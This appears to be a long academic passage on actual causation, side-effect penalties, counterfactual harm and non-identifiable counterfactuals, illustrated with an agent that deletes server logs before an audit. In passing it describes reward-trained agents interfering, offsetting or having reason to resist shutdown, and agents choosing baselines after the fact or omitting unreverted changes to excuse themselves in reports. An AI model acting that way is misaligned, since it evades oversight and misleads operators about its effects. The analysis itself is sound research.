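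In a test of the definitions, 46 undergraduates read stories about three people who constantly felt tired after two changes, such as starting to work at night and getting a stressful boss. The participants first said whether feeling tired was the more normal result of each change, and of both together. They then completed sentences such as "Working at night … the fact that Julien feels constantly tired" with "caused", "facilitated" or neither. When the definitions, applied to a participant's own beliefs, predicted "facilitated", 68% of the 116 answers agreed. When they predicted "caused", only 46% of the 224 answers agreed, and 52% were "facilitated". In a second experiment with 41 undergraduates, the definitions correctly predicted 14 of 16 judgments of facilitation, but only 11 of 25 judgments of causation.

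People evidently use a weaker notion than causing, more or less as defined. But the definition of causation is too broad, since people whose beliefs satisfied it chose the weaker word more than half the time. The second experiment offers a possible reason. Its participants rated how strongly the two events were related, and once the analysis included this rating, their background beliefs no longer significantly predicted which word they chose. Someone may believe that tiredness generally follows night work and still find the link too weak to say "caused". This explanation is tentative because the experiment had so few participants.

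### The least-changed world

Researchers in reasoning about action, an older branch of AI, order worlds for a different purpose. They want a program to infer the state of the world after an action from a short description of the action's direct effects. Nobody can list everything an action leaves unchanged (the frame problem) or all of its indirect effects (the ramification problem). One early answer to both problems was to assume that the world changes as little as possible.

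Prokopenko (2006), in *A preferential semantics for causal reasoning about action*, states this idea in a general form. Let w be the state before the action e, let [e] be the set of states in which the direct effects of e hold, and let L be the set of lawful states, those that break no known constraint. The possible results of the action are then

Res(w, e) = min(<_w, L ∩ [e]),

which means the lawful states with the right direct effects that are closest to w. One common ordering places state y closer to w than state z if everything that differs between w and y also differs between w and z, but not the other way round.

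This goes wrong in quite simple cases. Suppose a watch program sounds an alarm exactly when it is running and the log directory is missing, and an engineer's pager goes off exactly when the alarm sounds. At first the directory exists, the program is running, and the alarm and pager are silent. An agent then deletes the directory. Two lawful states are compatible with this:

| Watch program | Alarm | Pager | Changes besides the directory |
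|---|---|---|---|
| running | sounding | sounding | 2 |
| stopped | silent | silent | 1 |

If we count the changed facts, the least-changed world is the one in which deleting a directory has stopped the watch program. The common ordering, which checks whether one set of changes contains the other, isn't much better. Neither set does, so both worlds remain possible results. The constraints rule out some combinations of facts but don't specify which fact influences which.

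Prokopenko therefore adds a causal relation to the ordering. The procedure starts from the closest states in which the direct effects hold, whether or not those states are lawful. In the example, this is the state in which the directory is gone and everything else is as before. It then follows causal links from state to state until it reaches a state with no outgoing links. That state is a possible result if it is lawful and the direct effects still hold in it. One link leads from a missing directory to the alarm if the watch program is running, and another leads from the alarm to the pager. No link leads from a missing directory to a stopped program, so the procedure never reaches the wrong state.

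Least change can also discard a result that might occur. In a circuit devised by Thielscher, flipping a switch lights a bulb for an instant, before a relay opens another switch and turns the bulb off. A light detector may or may not react to the flash. If it does, the final state includes every change in the other possible final state plus the change in the detector, so least change rules it out. A procedure that follows the causal links through the flash keeps both results. An agent that deletes a directory and restores it a second later could likewise leave an alarm sounding, and comparing the files before and after would not show why.

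To follow the links correctly, the procedure has to track which facts have changed and can therefore set off further changes. Prokopenko runs it on "information states", each of which combines a state of the world with a record of these changes. This makes the search much larger, because m basic facts give 2^m world states but 2^m × 3^m information states. The alarm example has four facts, so it has 16 world states and 1,296 information states. However, the method can reproduce the results of every system built from Thielscher's causal rules, if we require the direct effects to hold at the end.

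Someone still has to supply the causal links, and an agent that does not know about the watch program will not predict the alarm. The method also measures change from the state before the action, which is only one possible baseline. Against that baseline, the missing logs are an effect of the deletion, even though the job would have removed them an hour later.

### Causal beliefs and intentions revealed by choices

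An agent's choices can show which causal links it believes in. *Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) considers a decision maker who ranks interventions, including conditional ones such as "if the disk is full, delete the directory". Suppose an agent whose task is to free disk space wants the logs gone by 04:00. We offer it a choice between leaving the directory alone and leaving it alone with a guarantee that the logs will be gone by then. An agent that knows the job will delete the logs in time is indifferent, because the guarantee adds nothing, while an agent that doesn't know about the job prefers the guarantee.

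In general, if the decision maker is indifferent between setting Y to y and setting both Y to y and Z to z, Halpern and Piermont infer that she believes setting Y to y would result in Z = z. The inference can fail if she doesn't care about Z. For example, an agent with no interest in the logs would be indifferent whether or not it knew about the job.

They prove that preferences fit some causal model exactly when they satisfy five axioms. One of these, cancellation, comes from earlier work in decision theory and allows us to represent the preferences by adding up utilities. The other four require that the decision maker has no doubt about the equations, that she expects every intervention to leave each variable with some value, that she thinks setting variables to the values they already have changes nothing, and that she does not believe influence runs in a circle. If the axioms hold, there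 is a causal model, a probability p(c) for each context c and a utility U for each outcome, such that she ranks interventions by

EU(A) = Σ p(c) × U(outcome of A in context c), summed over all contexts.

The model is unique, for the contexts she considers possible, if exactly one value of each variable passes the indifference test.

The theorem assumes that the decision maker can rank every possible intervention, and it covers only single decisions, whereas an agent's run usually contains many. The decision maker can be unsure about the context but not about the equations, so we have to model an agent's doubt about whether the job is switched on as uncertainty about the context. The model we recover is the agent's own, which may be wrong about the server.

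Ward and colleagues make a similar comparison when they ask whether another action would be just as good for the agent if the outcome were guaranteed. Their full definition of intention also requires that no smaller set of outcomes and circumstances would be enough. Oddly, this means that an agent cannot intentionally cause an outcome that it believes would be the same whatever it did. In the log example, an agent that knew about the job did not intentionally cause the logs to be missing at 04:00, even if it wanted them gone, though it may have intended them to be missing at 02:30.

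Ward and colleagues derive this from the claim that the decision would not be an actual cause of such an outcome. That claim fails under Halpern's definition when a backup mechanism would have removed the logs anyway, since the deletion still caused them to be missing. The conclusion still follows directly from their definition of intention, because guaranteeing an outcome that is already certain gives the agent no new reason to act differently.

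They also propose a test that needs only the agent's behaviour. It checks whether the agent acts differently when an outcome is guaranteed whatever the agent does. They tried it on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When a user wrote that they might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the message added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. This is some evidence that it gave the first answer to get the user medical attention.

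Another of their cases shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Applied literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the text with C-4 until the user named it, or that the mention made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In both explanations, the added sentence changed more than the one outcome it was meant to hold fixed.

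### Who supplies the ordering

The main objection to these accounts is that somebody supplies the ordering by hand and may build the verdict into it. The deletion became a cause of the crash only when we ranked a forbidden act as less normal than a broken job. A critic could say that we decided to blame the agent and then called the result causation. Halpern and Hitchcock expect this complaint and acknowledge that norms make actual causation subjective, socially constructed, value-laden, dependent on context and vague.

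They accept all of this but deny that it matters. In their view, we should look for objectivity in the equations. Actual causation is a more specialised notion, which people use after the event to assign responsibility. They cite Hitchcock and Knobe, who argue that people name a cause to identify what to correct. Restricting the agent's permissions makes sense if it broke a rule, but running the audit earlier makes more sense if it was doing its job.

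Others think it is a mistake to select causes this way. John Stuart Mill held that we have no right to call one condition of an event its cause and leave out the rest. Lewis called the practice "invidious discrimination", and Hall insists that a complete list of a fire's causes includes the oxygen as well as the lightning. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that both sides accept an objective causal structure and agree that practical concerns influence which cause people pick out. They disagree only about whether those concerns belong in the definition of actual causation. The dispute affects how we read reports, even if this makes it sound verbal. Someone who reads "My deletion did not cause the crash" cannot tell whether the agent is relying on a fact about the server or on its own view of what is normal.

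This approach also risks circularity. If the agent's only instruction was "Don't cause problems", we would have to know whether the deletion caused the crash before we could say whether it was forbidden. Halpern and Hitchcock therefore assume that we can identify the relevant norms before we judge causation, as we can with a rule about who may take pens.

A harder problem is that the framework can fit almost any verdict. Suppose someone's flowers die in hot weather because a neighbour fails to water them. Some philosophers say that such omissions are never causes, some that they always are, some that they are causes of a secondary kind, and some that it depends on whether the neighbour was supposed to water the flowers. Halpern and Hitchcock produce each verdict by adjusting the normality of the worlds or the importance of differences between them. They count this as an advantage because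 it shows what the philosophers disagree about, but it also means that we cannot use the framework to decide who is right. The framework could represent a prejudice just as well. Alicke found that people are more likely to say that someone caused a bad outcome if they think badly of that person. Halpern and Hitchcock answer that an ordering, like a choice of variables, needs a rational defence, but they leave open which considerations ought to count.

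One safeguard is to fix the ordering before anyone asks about causes. Bonnefon and colleagues did this by asking participants what was normal before asking what had caused the tiredness, although people who answer both questions in one sitting may try to make their answers agree. An operator could write down in advance what an agent may and may not delete. But that list would not settle whether a forbidden deletion departs further from normal than a scheduled job that fails to run, and the verdict on the crash depends on that comparison.

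## Choosing what the action is compared with

Setting D to 0 removes the agent's deletion but doesn't specify what the agent does at 02:00 instead. It could do nothing, take its usual action, take the action its operator had authorised, or take the best action available. Suppose the agent usually compresses old logs and leaves them in the directory, its instructions tell it to ask the operator before deleting anything, and its best option is to copy the logs to an archive the audit can also read. If it does nothing or compresses the logs, the job removes the directory at 03:00 and the audit crashes. If it copies them to the archive, the audit runs. If it asks the operator, the result depends on the answer.

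The but-for test can therefore give either result. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) remove the ambiguity by naming the alternatives. They define when one action rather than another caused one outcome rather than another, and otherwise follow Halpern's 2015 definition. For example, deleting the logs rather than archiving them caused the audit to crash rather than run, even by the but-for test, but deleting them rather than doing nothing caused the crash only if we hold fixed that the job deleted nothing.

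Experiments on recorded runs have the same gap. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes methods that delete, replace or neutralise one event in a run, rerun the agent from there, and subtract the new score from the old one. It uses one formula for all of them, ΔU(e) = U(τ) − U(τ[e → ∅]), where τ is the run and U its score. But the result for a delete command may differ depending on whether the command is removed, which compares it with doing nothing, or replaced with an archive command, which compares it with archiving.

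### Three baselines from research on side effects

The most detailed work on baselines concerns reinforcement learning agents, which learn from numerical rewards. A reward for crossing a room doesn't discourage an agent from breaking a vase on the way, and nobody can list everything it should leave alone. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, therefore subtract a general penalty for changing the world. At each step the agent receives

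r − β × d(s, s′),

where r is the reward for the task, s is the state the agent has reached, s′ is the baseline state, d measures the difference between the two states, and β is the weight of the penalty. They compare three baselines:

- **Starting state:** the state of the world when the agent began.
- **Inaction from the beginning:** the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing at all.
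- **Stepwise inaction:** the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action, with its earlier actions left in place.

Doing nothing here means taking an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. Suppose the agent's run starts at 01:50 and the deletion is its only action.

| Baseline | Logs in the baseline at 02:30 | Logs in the baseline at 04:00 | Are the missing logs an effect? |
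|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | present | present | yes, at both times |
| Inaction from the beginning | present | gone | at 02:30 but not at 04:00 |
| Stepwise inaction, applied to the deletion | present | gone | depends on how far ahead the comparison runs |

Comparing the outcome with the starting state gives the verdict many people would expect, but for a bad reason. This baseline measures all the change in the world during the run, whether or not the agent caused it. If the agent had done nothing and the job had deleted the logs, the comparison would still show that the logs had disappeared.

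Comparing with inaction from the beginning applies the but-for test to the whole run, and comparing with stepwise inaction applies it to one action. Both comparisons therefore fail in cases of preemption, and neither shows a difference at 04:00.

The simplest form of stepwise inaction compares the two worlds immediately after the action, when the logs are missing in one and present in the other. To catch later effects, researchers let both worlds continue with the agent doing nothing. Turner and colleagues, who introduced this baseline, compare the two worlds at a single future step. With this method, a comparison at 02:30 shows that the logs are missing because of the agent, but a comparison at 04:00 shows no effect.

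Krakovna and colleagues instead add up the differences over all future steps, weighting the difference k steps ahead by (1 − γ)γᵏ, where γ is between 0 and 1. If each step lasts ten minutes, the logs survive in the baseline for six steps, from 02:00 to 02:50. On a scale where losing logs that would otherwise have lasted forever scores 1, the deletion scores 1 − γ⁶, which is 0.47 if γ is 0.9 but only 0.06 if γ is 0.99. The score falls because a higher γ puts more weight on the distant future, when the logs would have been gone anyway.

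### Interference, offsetting and delayed effects

A penalty can also give the agent bad reasons to act. Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in small grid worlds, scoring the desired behaviour as 1 and the undesired behaviour as 0. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal square. The agent can reach the goal equally fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. Without a penalty, it usually left the dish alone and scored 0.8. With the starting state as the baseline, it scored 0 under two of the three measures of difference, because it took the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating the sushi. Both inaction baselines gave scores close to 1.

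This is called interference. On our server, the same penalty would give an agent a reason to switch off the 03:00 job, even if its own task had nothing to do with logs.

In another world, the belt carries a vase towards an edge where it will break, and the agent earns a reward for taking the vase off. Without a penalty, the agent scored 0.98. If the agent had done nothing from the beginning, the vase would have broken, so under that baseline an intact vase counts as a side effect. Krakovna and colleagues tested eight versions of the penalty with this baseline, and in five of them the agent took the vase off, collected its reward, and put the vase back to break, which is called offsetting. An agent with a reward for rescuing the logs might likewise copy them to safety before 03:00 and then delete the copy. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of this research, adds that such an agent would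 reverse its actions without considering what harm the reversal might do.

The stepwise inaction baseline prevented offsetting in every version because it penalises each change only once, at the step when the agent makes it. Once the agent has taken the vase off the belt, the next baseline includes an intact vase, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

However, an agent sometimes should undo what it has done. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses an example from Krakovna's later work in which an agent opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. A stepwise penalty that looks ahead counts the broken vase against the agent when it opens the door. The penalty is the same whether or not the agent then closes the door, so the agent has no reason to close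 it.

Krakovna and colleagues, in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), argue that the choice of baseline involves a trade-off. Restarting the baseline at every step removes the agent's incentive to undo useful results, but also its incentive to prevent delayed damage it has already set in motion. A baseline of inaction from the beginning preserves both incentives. They suggest using that baseline and relying on the reward to discourage the agent from undoing its task. If the agent earns 1 in every state where the vase is intact, it loses reward by putting the vase back on the belt, but it still has a reason to close the door.

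Lindner and colleagues have three objections. First, a reward large enough to protect the result of the task might also make the agent ignore damage that comes with that result. Second, many tasks have no clear finished state to reward. Third, an agent that keeps earning rewards after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off. They conclude that the problem of offsetting remains unsolved and that the field needs a new baseline.

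Reports can go wrong in the same ways. An agent that compares the final state with the starting state will list changes that other people made. An agent that considers each step separately may report that it disabled the alerts for a migration but omit that it never turned them back on, because it did nothing to the alerts at any later step.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

Both inaction baselines work badly if the agent is in continuous control of something. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car on a winding road. Doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash, so spilling coffee in the car adds no harm by comparison and isn't penalized. An agent that has to keep restarting a failing service could use the same comparison to excuse almost any damage short of a total outage.

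Comparing with the starting state may not help. Lindner and colleagues point out that if the agent took over from a human driver, the car was already moving in that state. Looking ahead can cause another problem if we assume that the agent does nothing after its current action. The agent may then jump without being able to plan its landing. Similarly, stopping a database for a two-minute upgrade would look like shutting it down for good.

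One remedy is to compare the action with a sensible default, such as following the road, instead of with doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues say such a default is hard to define without reference to the task. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design a safe default policy, though this takes time and is not always feasible.

### Default actions in definitions of harm

Research on harm has reached the same question from another direction. The most widely accepted philosophical account holds that an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this into a quantity by specifying a default action. If we know exactly what would have happened under the default, the harm is

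max(0, U(default outcome) − U(actual outcome)),

where U measures how well off the person is. If we don't know, we take the average over the possible default outcomes, given what we observed.

In their example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Survival is the same, but if the default is no treatment, treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0 and treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1, because half of the patients it kills would have recovered without it.

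Changing the default can change whether an action counts as harmful, even when the action, its result and the affected person's wishes stay the same. Suppose Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs. If she is a friend who owes him nothing, the default is that she keeps them, and Richens and colleagues calculate a harm of 0. If she works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the default is that she hands them over, and the harm is 1.

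The same reversal can occur on the server. Suppose an agent notices that the 03:00 job will delete logs the audit needs, and lets the job run. If the agent's task was to edit documents, the natural default is to leave the job alone, so the agent did no harm. But the default is to pause the job if the agent's task was to make sure the audit succeeded, and in that case it did harm by letting the job run.

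After choosing the default, we still have to decide which consequences to count. In another example from Richens and colleagues, Alice robs Bob a moment before Eve would have robbed him. The equations are the same as in the log example, with Alice as the agent and Eve as the job. If the default is that Alice doesn't rob Bob, the total harm she does is 0, because Eve would have taken everything. Her direct harm, which leaves out her influence on Eve, is 1. Richens and colleagues treat these as different kinds of harm and choose between them according to the question being asked. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeller too much freedom to tailor the result.

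Beckers and colleagues use a default level of well-being instead of a default action. By their definition, an action harms someone if it leaves them below that level and choosing it over some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one. For example, they judge that a customer who decides not to tip a waiter harms him in the United States, where he can expect a tip, but not in European countries where he can't.

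Critics argue that comparing an action with a default gives the wrong answer when the default itself goes badly. Suppose a doctor prescribes the standard medicine and the patient has a rare and severe allergic reaction. If the default is to follow standard practice, the doctor's action is the same as the default, so the calculated harm is 0. Richens and colleagues reply that someone who asks whether the medicine harmed the patient wants a comparison with no medicine. That comparison gives the expected answer, but only because they choose the default to suit the question.

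Comparing outcomes with a default level of well-being can make a bystander count as having done harm. Richens and colleagues imagine that Eve plans to rob Bob but would not dare to if he were holding a golf club. Alice, who knows nothing about this and owes Bob nothing, keeps her golf clubs, and Eve robs him. For Eve's robbery to count as harm, the default level must be higher than Bob's well-being after the robbery. But then Alice also harmed him, since giving him the clubs would have prevented it. If we instead use default actions, Alice's can be keeping her clubs and Eve's can be not robbing anyone, so only Eve counts as having harmed Bob.

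The list of alternatives can matter as much as the default. Beckers and colleagues describe an autonomous car that will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds. Its manufacturer allows a driver 10 seconds to respond to an alert, which is too long, so the car steers into a safety fence and injures its driver, Bob. If it had done nothing, the collision would have injured him more severely. With only these two options in the model, the car harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, because the alternative was worse. Bob insists that he could have avoided both crashes if the car had alerted him. If we add this third option and believe him, the car strictly harmed him. The model shows that Bob and the manufacturer disagree about what else the car could have done, though Beckers and colleagues don't try to settle that disagreement.

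### Can the baseline be derived?

Neither group offers a general method for choosing the default. Beckers and colleagues think reasonable people can disagree about it, for instance when judging whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending their life. Richens and colleagues liken questions about harm to asking whether a treatment is effective, which makes no sense until we specify what to compare the treatment with.

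Choosing what to compare an action with makes the answer only partly subjective. Once a clinical trial specifies a placebo, the treatment's effect relative to it is a matter of fact. Two people can disagree about whether an agent should have archived the logs or left them alone, yet agree on what would have happened in each case. Their values affect the answer when they treat one alternative as what the agent owed its user, just as people's values affect how they rank possible worlds by normality.

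Several proposals try to narrow the choice. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph to find the consequences of achieving the goal. The agent must not undo these, but it may undo its other effects. This would distinguish the rescued vase from the open door, but the method requires a causal graph and a task with a definite goal. It also doesn't specify what the agent would otherwise have done.

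We can also compare the action with what a person would have decided. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) discusses a proposal by Kosoy for agents that can hand any decision to a human. The baseline is the expected performance of an agent that always does so. In the log example, we would have to estimate what the operator would have decided at 02:00. This seems fairer than comparing the agent with an idle machine, but someone still has to justify using the operator's judgment as the standard.

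*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does without a fixed default by comparing pairs of actions. An individual suffers harm if the action that is better on average turns out worse for them than the other one. But *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (2025) warns that rankings based on counterfactual harm can go round in a circle. Suppose three cleanup scripts score as follows on three equally common kinds of server:

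| Script | Server type 1 | Server type 2 | Server type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

B does better than A on two of the three types, C does better than B on two, and A does better than C on two. Whichever script we choose, another would have done better on most servers. Comparing all three with one fixed default prevents this cycle, because each script then has a single expected harm, but a different default may produce a different ranking.

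Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, answer the more general charge that preferences that depend on counterfactual outcomes are incoherent. They show that these preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility if we describe each outcome together with what would have happened under the other decisions. If we describe outcomes only by what actually happened, the preferences can depend on which actions are available. This defence makes it reasonable to care about alternatives, but it doesn't determine which alternative should be the baseline.

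Other recent work mostly adopts a baseline without settling which one is best. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses stepwise inaction for the reasons Krakovna and colleagues gave. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows how observers can approximately infer how much harm an AI system believes its decisions cause, but only relative to a baseline decision the observers specify.

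*Owner-Harm* (2026) is about agents that damage the interests of whoever deploys them. It defines harm as a final state that is worse for the owner than the starting state, where one of the agent's actions caused the change. Because the agent must have caused the change, it isn't blamed for what the job deletes. But the definition misses some losses. If a customer pays the owner $100 during the run and the agent wastes $50 of it, the owner still ends up richer than at the start.

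If no baseline is right for every purpose, the timing of the choice matters. An agent that chooses after the crash can compare its deletion with doing nothing and report that the deletion made no difference to the audit. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for pricing the risks that agents take, prevents this by writing the default action into a contract that the operator cannot change after seeing the charge. The proposal also compares the results of the actual and default actions at the very next step. The deletion would therefore count as a side effect even though the job was due an hour later, provided that the contract covers the logs and the agent cannot easily restore them.

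Without such a contract, an agent can still state what it is comparing its action with. It could report, "If I had left the directory alone, the audit would still have crashed; if I had archived the logs, it would have run." This is true on every baseline discussed here, and it gives the operator the facts needed to judge the deletion without settling which of the two the agent should have done.

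## What chance leaves undetermined

The claim "if I had archived the logs, the audit would have run" assumes that archiving always works. Suppose it doesn't. The agent can copy the logs to the archive by route a or route b, but has time for only one attempt before the 03:00 job deletes the directory. Long records show that each route succeeds on half of all nights. Tonight the agent takes route a, the copy arrives, and the audit runs. Would route b have worked too?

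### Same success rates, opposite answers

The records fit at least two models of the server. In model 1, both routes use the same network connection, which is up on half the nights. In model 2, the archive accepts uploads from only one route each night, chosen at random. In both models, we can think of the hidden condition as a coin toss.

| Hidden coin | Model 1, route a | Model 1, route b | Model 2, route a | Model 2, route b |
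|---|---|---|---|---|
| heads | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | fails |
| tails | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |

Route a succeeded, so the coin landed heads. Route b would then have succeeded in model 1 and failed in model 2.

More experiments won't distinguish the two models if the agent takes only one route per night. Even if it chose at random for 10,000 nights, each route would succeed about half the time under both models. Using both routes on the same night would distinguish them, but many choices don't allow this, such as whether to delete a directory or leave it alone.

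*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a similar example, borrowed from Judea Pearl, in which a player guesses the result of a fair coin toss. In the first version, the player wins if the guess is right. In the second, the player wins if the coin lands heads, whatever the guess. Changing the guess has an average effect of zero in both versions, but on any particular toss it would have changed whether the player won in the first version and not in the second.

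These are the two extremes of a continuous range. On any night, both routes would work, only a would, only b would, or neither would. *Quantum oracles give an advantage for identifying classical counterfactuals* (2025) points out that specifying how often each of four possibilities occurs takes three numbers, since the fourth follows from the rest. The success rates of the two routes supply only two. If both routes would work on a share q of nights, then only a would work on ½ − q, only b on ½ − q, and neither on q. Given that a succeeded, the probability that b would have succeeded is q ÷ ½, or 2q. Since q can be anything from 0 to ½, this probability can be anything from 0 to 1.

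Researchers call such a counterfactual non-identifiable because several models fit all the observations and experiments but imply different answers. De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, notes that even randomised experiments cannot falsify many counterfactual statements. He proposes a way of writing causal models that keeps everything experiments can establish and has the analyst choose the rest explicitly.

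Some counterfactuals have a definite answer. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) studies which ones we could compute if we knew the results of every possible experiment. In both models of our example, if the agent had copied nothing, the job would have deleted the logs and the audit would have crashed. The agent can therefore say that making the copy, rather than doing nothing, saved the audit. Chance leaves open only whether taking route a rather than route b made a difference.

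### Abduction, intervention and prediction

On the night of the crash, we could keep the context fixed because we knew it. When part of it is hidden, we must first infer what we can about it. The full computation has three steps:

1. **Abduction:** use what happened to update the probabilities of the hidden conditions.
2. **Intervention:** set the action to the alternative.
3. **Prediction:** work out the result, using the updated probabilities.

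In the archive example, we infer by abduction that the coin landed heads. We then replace route a with route b and read the result from the table. This procedure gives opposite answers for the two models because they assign different outcomes to route b when the coin lands heads.

If we skip abduction and toss the coin again, route b has a 50% chance. That is the right forecast for tomorrow night, but it doesn't answer the counterfactual question. The introductory article *What is a counterfactual?* explains the difference using a dice game. To say what would have happened after another move, we have to know whether the player would have got the same roll or a new one.

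Observations often narrow down the hidden conditions without identifying them exactly. *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemi, Lally and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a patient whose blood sugar rises after an insulin injection. This result is rare, so it tells us something about the patient. But many combinations of hidden factors could have produced it, so the prediction for another treatment is still a set of probabilities.

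### The Gumbel-max model

To get a single answer, we have to assume something about how the hidden conditions work. The best-known assumption comes from Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*. They wanted to know whether patients who died under a doctor's care would have lived if a learned treatment policy had made the decisions. They assume that each outcome j occurs or not according to the rule

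Y = argmaxⱼ { log P(Y = j | X = x) + gⱼ }.

Here X is the action and the state in which the agent took it, and Y is the outcome. Each possible outcome j has a score equal to the logarithm of its probability plus a random number gⱼ, and the outcome with the highest score happens. To draw gⱼ, we pick u uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and compute −log(−log u). These numbers follow the standard Gumbel distribution, which ensures that each outcome happens with exactly its original probability.

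The random numbers serve as the hidden coin. For abduction, we can draw many sets of them and keep only those that give the outcome we observed. For each set we kept, we then substitute the probabilities for the other action and see which outcome has the highest score.

This model has a property that Oberst and Sontag call counterfactual stability. Suppose outcome i occurred. Let pᵢ be its probability under the actual action and pᵢ′ its probability under the alternative, and define pⱼ and pⱼ′ in the same way for another outcome j. Stability requires that

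if pᵢ′/pᵢ ≥ pⱼ′/pⱼ, then j would not have occurred under the alternative.

The result can only switch to an outcome whose probability grew by a larger factor than the probability of the outcome we saw.

In the archive example, success and failure each have a probability of ½ under both routes, so both ratios are 1. Stability then rules out failure, so route b would have succeeded, and the Gumbel-max model agrees with model 1. The formula also shows this. The logarithms are the same for both routes and the random numbers don't change, so the formula selects the same outcome. No record of the server supports this answer over the one from model 2.

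Oberst and Sontag motivate stability with an example in which an action has four possible outcomes, with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and outcome 2 occurs. Under another action, the probabilities are 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. One simple model, which divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the outcomes in order and picks a random point, implies that outcome 3 would have occurred instead. Most people would find this odd, because the change of action made outcome 3 less likely and left outcome 2 as likely as before. Stability rules out this answer, which the data cannot exclude.

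When there are only two actions and two outcomes, stability implies monotonicity, which means that the action with the higher success rate never fails in a case where the other would have succeeded. Monotonicity can be false. In their work on harm, Richens and colleagues compare two treatments that raise the survival rate by the same amount. One kills some patients who would have recovered without it, while the other makes nobody worse off, so we can't tell from survival rates alone whether monotonicity holds.

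Stability also favours the conclusion that the agent's choice made no difference. If route a had failed, the model would imply that route b would have failed too. An agent that relied on the model could use this to excuse every failed copy, and the success rates would never contradict it.

Oberst and Sontag use their model to select cases for experts to review. In a simulation of 1,000 patients with sepsis, they trained a treatment policy on records that omitted blood sugar and diabetes. The policy was worse than the one that had produced the records, but standard evaluation methods rated it better. About 10% of the patients had died but, according to the model, would most likely have lived under the new policy. For one of these patients, the new policy would have stopped treatment while blood sugar was dangerously low. The counterfactual was wrong because the learned probabilities were wrong,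 and comparing it with the patient's full record exposed the mistake.

In *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021) use the same model to find a few changes to a series of actions that would have improved the result. Their answers depend on the same untestable assumption.

### Probabilities that nothing in the evidence supports

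Even people who accept stability may not want the numbers that the Gumbel-max model produces. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, show this with a system that has three states and one action. (A Markov decision process is a model that gives the probability of each next state, for every current state and action.)

| Current state | Next state 0 | Next state 1 | Next state 2 |
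|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The system was in state 0 and moved to state 1. If it had been in state 1 instead, it could only have gone to state 0 or state 2. Both were equally likely from state 0, and neither occurred, so the observation gives no reason to favour one of them. Lally and colleagues argue that the probabilities should therefore stay at their ordinary values of 0.4 and 0.6, but the Gumbel-max model gives 0.35 and 0.65.

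The shift comes from abduction. Because state 1 had the highest score, the random numbers for states 0 and 2 cannot have been very large. But state 0, which is now the less likely of the two, needs a large random number to beat state 2. The observation therefore reduces state 0's chances only because of the formula. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) discusses the same example and likewise concludes that nothing we learned from the observation explains the bias. It also objects to stability itself and proposes an alternative without this constraint.

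The observation can also have no effect, in which case the model returns the ordinary probabilities. Kazemi and colleagues prove that this happens when no outcome is possible in both the actual and the counterfactual situation. An imagined run may drift so far from the real one that this happens at many steps, and what looks like an account of how the real run would have gone is then a forecast for a typical run.

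### Reporting a range

Instead of choosing one model, we can work out the lowest and highest answers that any compatible model gives. Suppose route a succeeds with probability p and route b with probability r. Given that a succeeded, the probability that b would have succeeded lies between

max(0, (r − (1 − p)) / p) and min(1, r / p).

The lower bound comes from placing as many of b's successes as possible on nights when a fails. Those nights make up a share 1 − p of the total, so any successes beyond that share must fall on nights when a succeeds. The upper bound comes from placing as many of b's successes as possible on the nights when a succeeds.

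| Success rate of a | Success rate of b | Chance that b would have succeeded, given that a did |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 89% to 100% |
| 90% | 20% | 11% to 22% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% |

The range is widest when both results depend heavily on chance. With only two outcomes, monotonicity always gives the top of the range, so the Gumbel-max model does too.

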